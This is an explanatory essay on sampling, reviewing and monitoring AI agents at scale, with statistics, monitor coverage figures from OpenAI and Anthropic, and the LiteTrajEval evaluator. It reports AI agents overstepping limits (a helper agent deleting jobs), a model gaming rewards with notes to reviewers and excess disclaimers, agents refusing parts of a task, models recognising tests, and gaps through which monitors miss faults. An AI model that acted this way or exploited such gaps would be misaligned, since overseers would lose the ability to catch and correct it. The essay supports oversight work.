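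The right to reach a person matters because an agent's mistakes often affect people who never asked it for anything. The owner of the wrongly chosen computing job could not have seen the conversation that led the agent to it. Outsiders will often notice such damage before the firm does, as the owners of stolen Instagram accounts did. Each message, order or code change from an agent should therefore include a way to contact somebody who can pause the agent. That person should check the complaint before taking any further action, because an attacker could use the same contact to stop legitimate work or give the agent false instructions.

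## Reviewing the work of AI agents at deployment scale

People can approve only a small share of AI agents' actions in advance, so firms have to review most of the work afterwards. Contact centres review a sample of conversations, which have a clear beginning and end and take a few minutes to read. An AI agent may work for days, split its task among helper agents and leave a log of thousands of steps, so a firm has to decide what counts as one case before it can draw a sample.

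### What to sample

A reviewer can examine a single action, a whole trajectory, everything agents did for one user over several weeks, or the combined work of a group of agents. Larger units take longer to read but reveal faults that are not visible in smaller ones.

Suppose an agent has to prepare a sales report for a supplier. It exports the customer database to a working file, calculates the totals there, and shares the folder with the supplier. Exporting data and sharing a folder are both normal steps, but together they give an outside company every customer's address. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps would have no reason to object.

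If a firm's agents take a million actions a day and each task takes 400 actions, they produce 2,500 trajectories a day. If reviewers can read 10,000 actions a day, the firm can sample either 1% of actions or 25 whole trajectories at random. To notice the leak, a reviewer has to see both the export and the sharing. If the firm samples actions independently, the chance that both are in the sample is 0.01², or one in 10,000, and they might still go to different reviewers. If it samples trajectories, the chance is one in 100. More generally, if a firm reviews a share s of its agents' actions, the chance of sampling all k steps needed to see a fault is sᵏ when it samples actions and s when it samples trajectories.

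For a fault that shows in one action, such as publishing a password, both methods catch the same number on average. Sampling actions then gives a more precise estimate of the fault rate, because actions within a trajectory tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of actions per trajectory and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same trajectory. With 400 actions per trajectory and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 5, so 10,000 actions from 25 trajectories provide about as much information as 2,000 independent actions.

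OpenAI moved from monitoring individual actions to monitoring whole trajectories after problems with a long-running model that its staff were using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can stop the session and alert the user.

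Some faults are spread over many trajectories. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's document, attackers have used stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This requires keeping records, and the company plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer it kept none.

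A group of agents can also cause harm that a reviewer can't understand from any single log. The same blog describes an agent at Anthropic that started helper agents without permission checks because some instructions were out of date. One helper deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring covered neither the main agent nor its helpers, so Anthropic learned of the mistake from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Logs should link each helper to the agent that started it, so that a reviewer can sample the whole group as one case.

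### Making a long trajectory short enough to judge

Very long logs cost more to process and can make even an LLM judge overlook details. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a Huawei system that shortens each trajectory to a fixed length and has a judge read it once.

Once for each type of work, a language model studies outputs from earlier trajectories and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. Ordinary software then applies these rules to each new trajectory and marks every step as normal, a warning or an error. It also condenses long tool results and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier step.

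If the log still exceeds the limit (50,000 characters in the tests), the software cuts the longest outputs of normal steps first, then those of warnings and finally those of errors. Each step keeps a minimum amount of text, which is larger for warnings and errors. Within a step, the software prioritizes passages that are relevant to the task and don't repeat each other. The judge then names the steps that went wrong, explains the cause and scores the work.

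In one test case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The AI agent offered to cancel the hose, the customer agreed, and the agent used a tool that can only cancel whole orders. The tool worked as designed, so an error message would not have revealed the fault. LiteTrajEval's judge identified both the misleading offer and the cancellation. AgentRx, an existing system that calls a model several times per trajectory, identified an unrelated breach of policy instead.

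Phan and colleagues tested both systems with the same model, GPT-5-mini, on 73 failed trajectories in which people had already marked 109 faults. Their agreement figures leave out trajectories in which a system found nothing, but the table includes them and combines the two test sets.

| | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval's rules without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trajectories in which it reported a fault | 69 of 73 | 68 of 73 | 34 of 73 |
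| Marked faults located to within three steps | 87 (80%) | 51 (47%) | 28 (26%) |
| Cost per trajectory | 0.6 cents | 3.4 cents | |
| Time per trajectory | 25 seconds | 219 seconds | |

The method is clearly cheaper and faster, but its gain in accuracy is less certain. A system that names more steps has more chances to land near a marked fault, and in the garden hose case LiteTrajEval named three steps while AgentRx named one. Every test trajectory had failed, so a judge that always reported a fault would have scored 73 out of 73, and the test can't measure the false alarm rate. The shopping trajectories averaged 36,000 characters, already within the limit, so most of the evidence on compression comes from the other set. The method also cuts the most from normal-looking steps, which could remove the evidence of a fault made up entirely of such steps.

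Huawei has tried LiteTrajEval on an agent that diagnoses incidents on its cloud platform. The agent produces hundreds of trajectories a day, and LiteTrajEval can judge all of them. Staff found the faults it reported plausible, but they had no labelled cases to check them against.

Judging the 2,500 daily trajectories in the earlier example would cost about $15 a day, at 0.6 cents each. Having people check the judge's results would cost far more. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of good trajectories and a person needed an hour to check each one, the false alarms alone would take about 125 hours a day.

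### What developers monitor now

The most detailed public accounts describe how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor agents used inside the companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers: probes read signals from inside the model, a second model reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows. People then respond to the remaining cases.

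Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports their estimate that the system was set up to monitor between 75% and 94% of what agents did on the company's most capable models, and 99.2% of what its internal Codex agents did. However, about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored was missed from May to July because of a gap that OpenAI has since closed. The system also did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all such training for its most capable models.

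People review very little of this agent activity. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories by March and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. OpenAI could not yet measure how many faults the monitor missed. In August, the company began requiring staff to halt the process if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

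Anthropic samples some kinds of internal traffic much more heavily than others. The first two columns of the table come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The third column gives the detection delay from the earlier formula, assuming the monitor recognises every fault it reads.

| Internal traffic | Share a monitor reads | Average number of instances until it reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
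| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 5,000 |

These rates apply to single requests, and an agent makes many requests during a long task. If an agent made 400 requests in the 0.2% category, there would be a 55% chance that a monitor read at least one. For that category the monitor also reads the prompt, which usually includes the agent's earlier steps, so a request from late in the task could reveal much of the trajectory.

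A second filter removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag invented attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have independently flagged, but this is weak evidence that it catches subtle cases if employees notice only obvious ones.

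The difference could be large. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of traffic, the monitor flags 80% of the faults it reads, the filter keeps 70% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 40%

The published figure would be 80%, but people would recognise only 40% of faults.

### One fault in every copy

Unlike human representatives, copies of one model share most of their habits, so reviewers can pool cases from all the copies to learn about the model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models search ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and group the faults they found. From the text alone, the models identified known differences between versions, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's.

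But a shared fault also affects many more people. Suppose each of the 100 representatives handles 1,000 conversations a month, and one of them misreads a refund rule that matters in 5% of conversations. That representative misinforms 50 customers a month. An AI agent that handles all 100,000 conversations and makes the same mistake misinforms 5,000. If reviewers check a random 2% of conversations, they first find either mistake after 50 instances on average, which takes a month for the representative and about seven hours for the AI agent. Each further day before the correction adds fewer than two misinformed customers for the representative and 167 for the AI agent.

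One example of a shared fault is the flattery that OpenAI trained into GPT-4o in 2025. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces it to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery became so bad that OpenAI withdrew an update. Withdrawing an update affects every copy at once, which coaching could not do for a hundred human representatives. According to the essay, however, the remaining version still did harm.

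Copies of a model differ in practice because firms give them different instructions, tools and data. Reviewers can learn little about a model's work on invoices from a sample of its coding work, so firms should sample each type of work separately.

### When reviewers cannot judge the work

Reading more trajectories doesn't help a reviewer who cannot recognise the errors in them. Suppose 10% of an agent's scientific analyses contain a serious error and reviewers recognise 30% of those errors. They will measure an error rate of 3%, however many analyses they read.

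Help from a model might raise that 30%. In the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone, but only on multiple-choice questions. Newer results show that models are getting better at finding faults. Sheahan found that GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to human experts' than those of the older o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5 also found more of the real faults without a matching rise in false alarms. LiteTrajEval can narrow a long search to a few steps.

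Both studies compare models with human labels, but neither tests whether a person without the relevant expertise makes better decisions with a model's help. That person still has to decide whether the model is right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a case in which reviewers got this decision wrong. Automated monitors flagged some of the simulated tasks the company trains its models on, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Model assistance is therefore a good way to direct reviewers' attention, but there is not yet enough evidence to let non-experts approve expert work based on a model's explanation.

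Firms can avoid part of the problem by asking for work that is easier to check than to produce. A reviewer who cannot follow a long program can still run tests on it, and software can verify a formal proof. This doesn't help with questions such as whether a research plan is sensible. For those, firms can mix cases that experts have already judged into the reviewers' work and measure how often the reviewers agree with the experts, with and without a model's help.

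### When nobody complains

Customers notice only some faults, but their irritation is a useful sign of problems. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one of them, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without saying whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran it and reported losing all the data.

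When an agent reorganises a database overnight, no customer is there to complain if something goes wrong. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers a case in which Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A customer would probably have objected to such a refusal within minutes.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and nothing they would have flagged reached a reviewer. A reviewer who receives no alerts can't tell from that alone whether the work is clean or the monitoring is off. A firm can find out by sending a known test case through the system every day and checking that an alert arrives.

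Firms can also look for substitutes for complaints. If colleagues undo an agent's code change within a week, restart a job that it stopped or restore a file that it deleted, something has probably gone wrong. Like repeat contacts, these signals don't depend on anyone rating the work, but they include some harmless cases. They also miss problems in work that nobody uses or checks.

### When the agent expects an inspection

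Random audits can change how representatives behave even in conversations that nobody reviews. Let s be the chance of a review, q the chance that the reviewer spots a violation, P the penalty and G the gain from cutting a corner. A representative who cares only about money will follow the rules when

s × q × P > G

Suppose skipping an identity check saves time worth 50p in bonus pay. If the firm reviews 2% of calls and reviewers spot 80% of the skipped checks in those calls, the penalty has to exceed £0.50/0.016, or about £31, to make skipping unprofitable. Doubling the reviews would halve the penalty needed.

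A model has no obvious equivalent of P. It has no bonus to lose, and a reviewer's verdict changes its later behaviour only if somebody retrains it, alters its instructions or withdraws it. A model might behave well because it expects misconduct to lead to retraining, but nobody knows how large that effect is, so a firm cannot calculate a review rate that would deter misconduct.

Training a model on reviewers' verdicts can also teach it unwanted behavior. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had apparently learned to do this from tasks that mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. It later added a classifier to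 monitor riskier training, designed so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it.

Models can sometimes recognise tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a limit on what its tests can show. Conversely, Anthropic's preliminary investigation of incidents disclosed in July suggests that Claude models may have continued to believe they were in a simulation after seeing evidence that they had reached the real internet.

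A simple example shows how much recognition could distort a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its ordinary tasks but only 0.1% of those it takes for a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The test result will be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 0.3%

A random sample of ordinary work would give about 2%, as long as the agent does not mistake that work for a test. The firm should pick the sample after the work is finished, so that nothing in the task can reveal whether anyone will review it. After its representatives learned to recognise test callers, the IRS similarly began to sample real calls.

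The sample also has to include every kind of work, and current monitoring may not cover all of it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside test found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system as it stood in July.

### How well each review practice transfers

Random sampling transfers well to AI agents because its mathematics doesn't depend on who did the work, but reviewing each sample takes longer. The contact centre's 500 hours of review a month covered 2,000 conversations. At an hour per trajectory, they would cover only 500. By the rule of three, 500 reviews that find no faults are consistent with a fault rate of up to 0.6%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000. A sample of 500 is enough to monitor ordinary mistakes but far too small to rule out rare disasters.

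Reading cases that the monitor did not flag matters more for AI agents than for contact centres, because fewer people complain about the faults it misses. OpenAI audits current internal traffic as one of its checks on its monitors. If Anthropic's researchers used ten of their 50 weekly readings for randomly chosen unflagged trajectories, they would read 520 of these a year. Even if they found no faults in a year, the fault rate in unflagged traffic could still be almost 0.6%. Random reading can reveal unexpected kinds of fault, but to measure how often a monitor misses rare attacks, developers have to plant realistic ones and follow them through to a human decision.

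Calibration sessions are useful only when a participant can establish the right answer, which is harder for code than for a refund. Sessions about expert work should therefore start with cases whose outcome is known, such as a program that later failed. Dismissed flags would also be worth reviewing, since a wrong dismissal hides a fault that the monitor had already found. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

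The statistical correction of an LLM judge works the same way for trajectories as for conversations, but it relies on human verdicts, so any errors reviewers make for lack of expertise affect the final figure. It also needs cases that people have scored, and Huawei was still working on that labelling for LiteTrajEval.

Coaching changes the most, because a correction can reach every copy of an agent. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and replayed a small set of the original situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults, and reinstated each flagged task only after fixing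 it.

A firm that buys its agents from a developer usually cannot retrain them, but it can change their instructions, tools and permissions, and report faults to the developer. Whoever corrects an agent should keep some test cases and at least one monitor out of training, because a model trained against every available check may learn to pass them all without doing better work.
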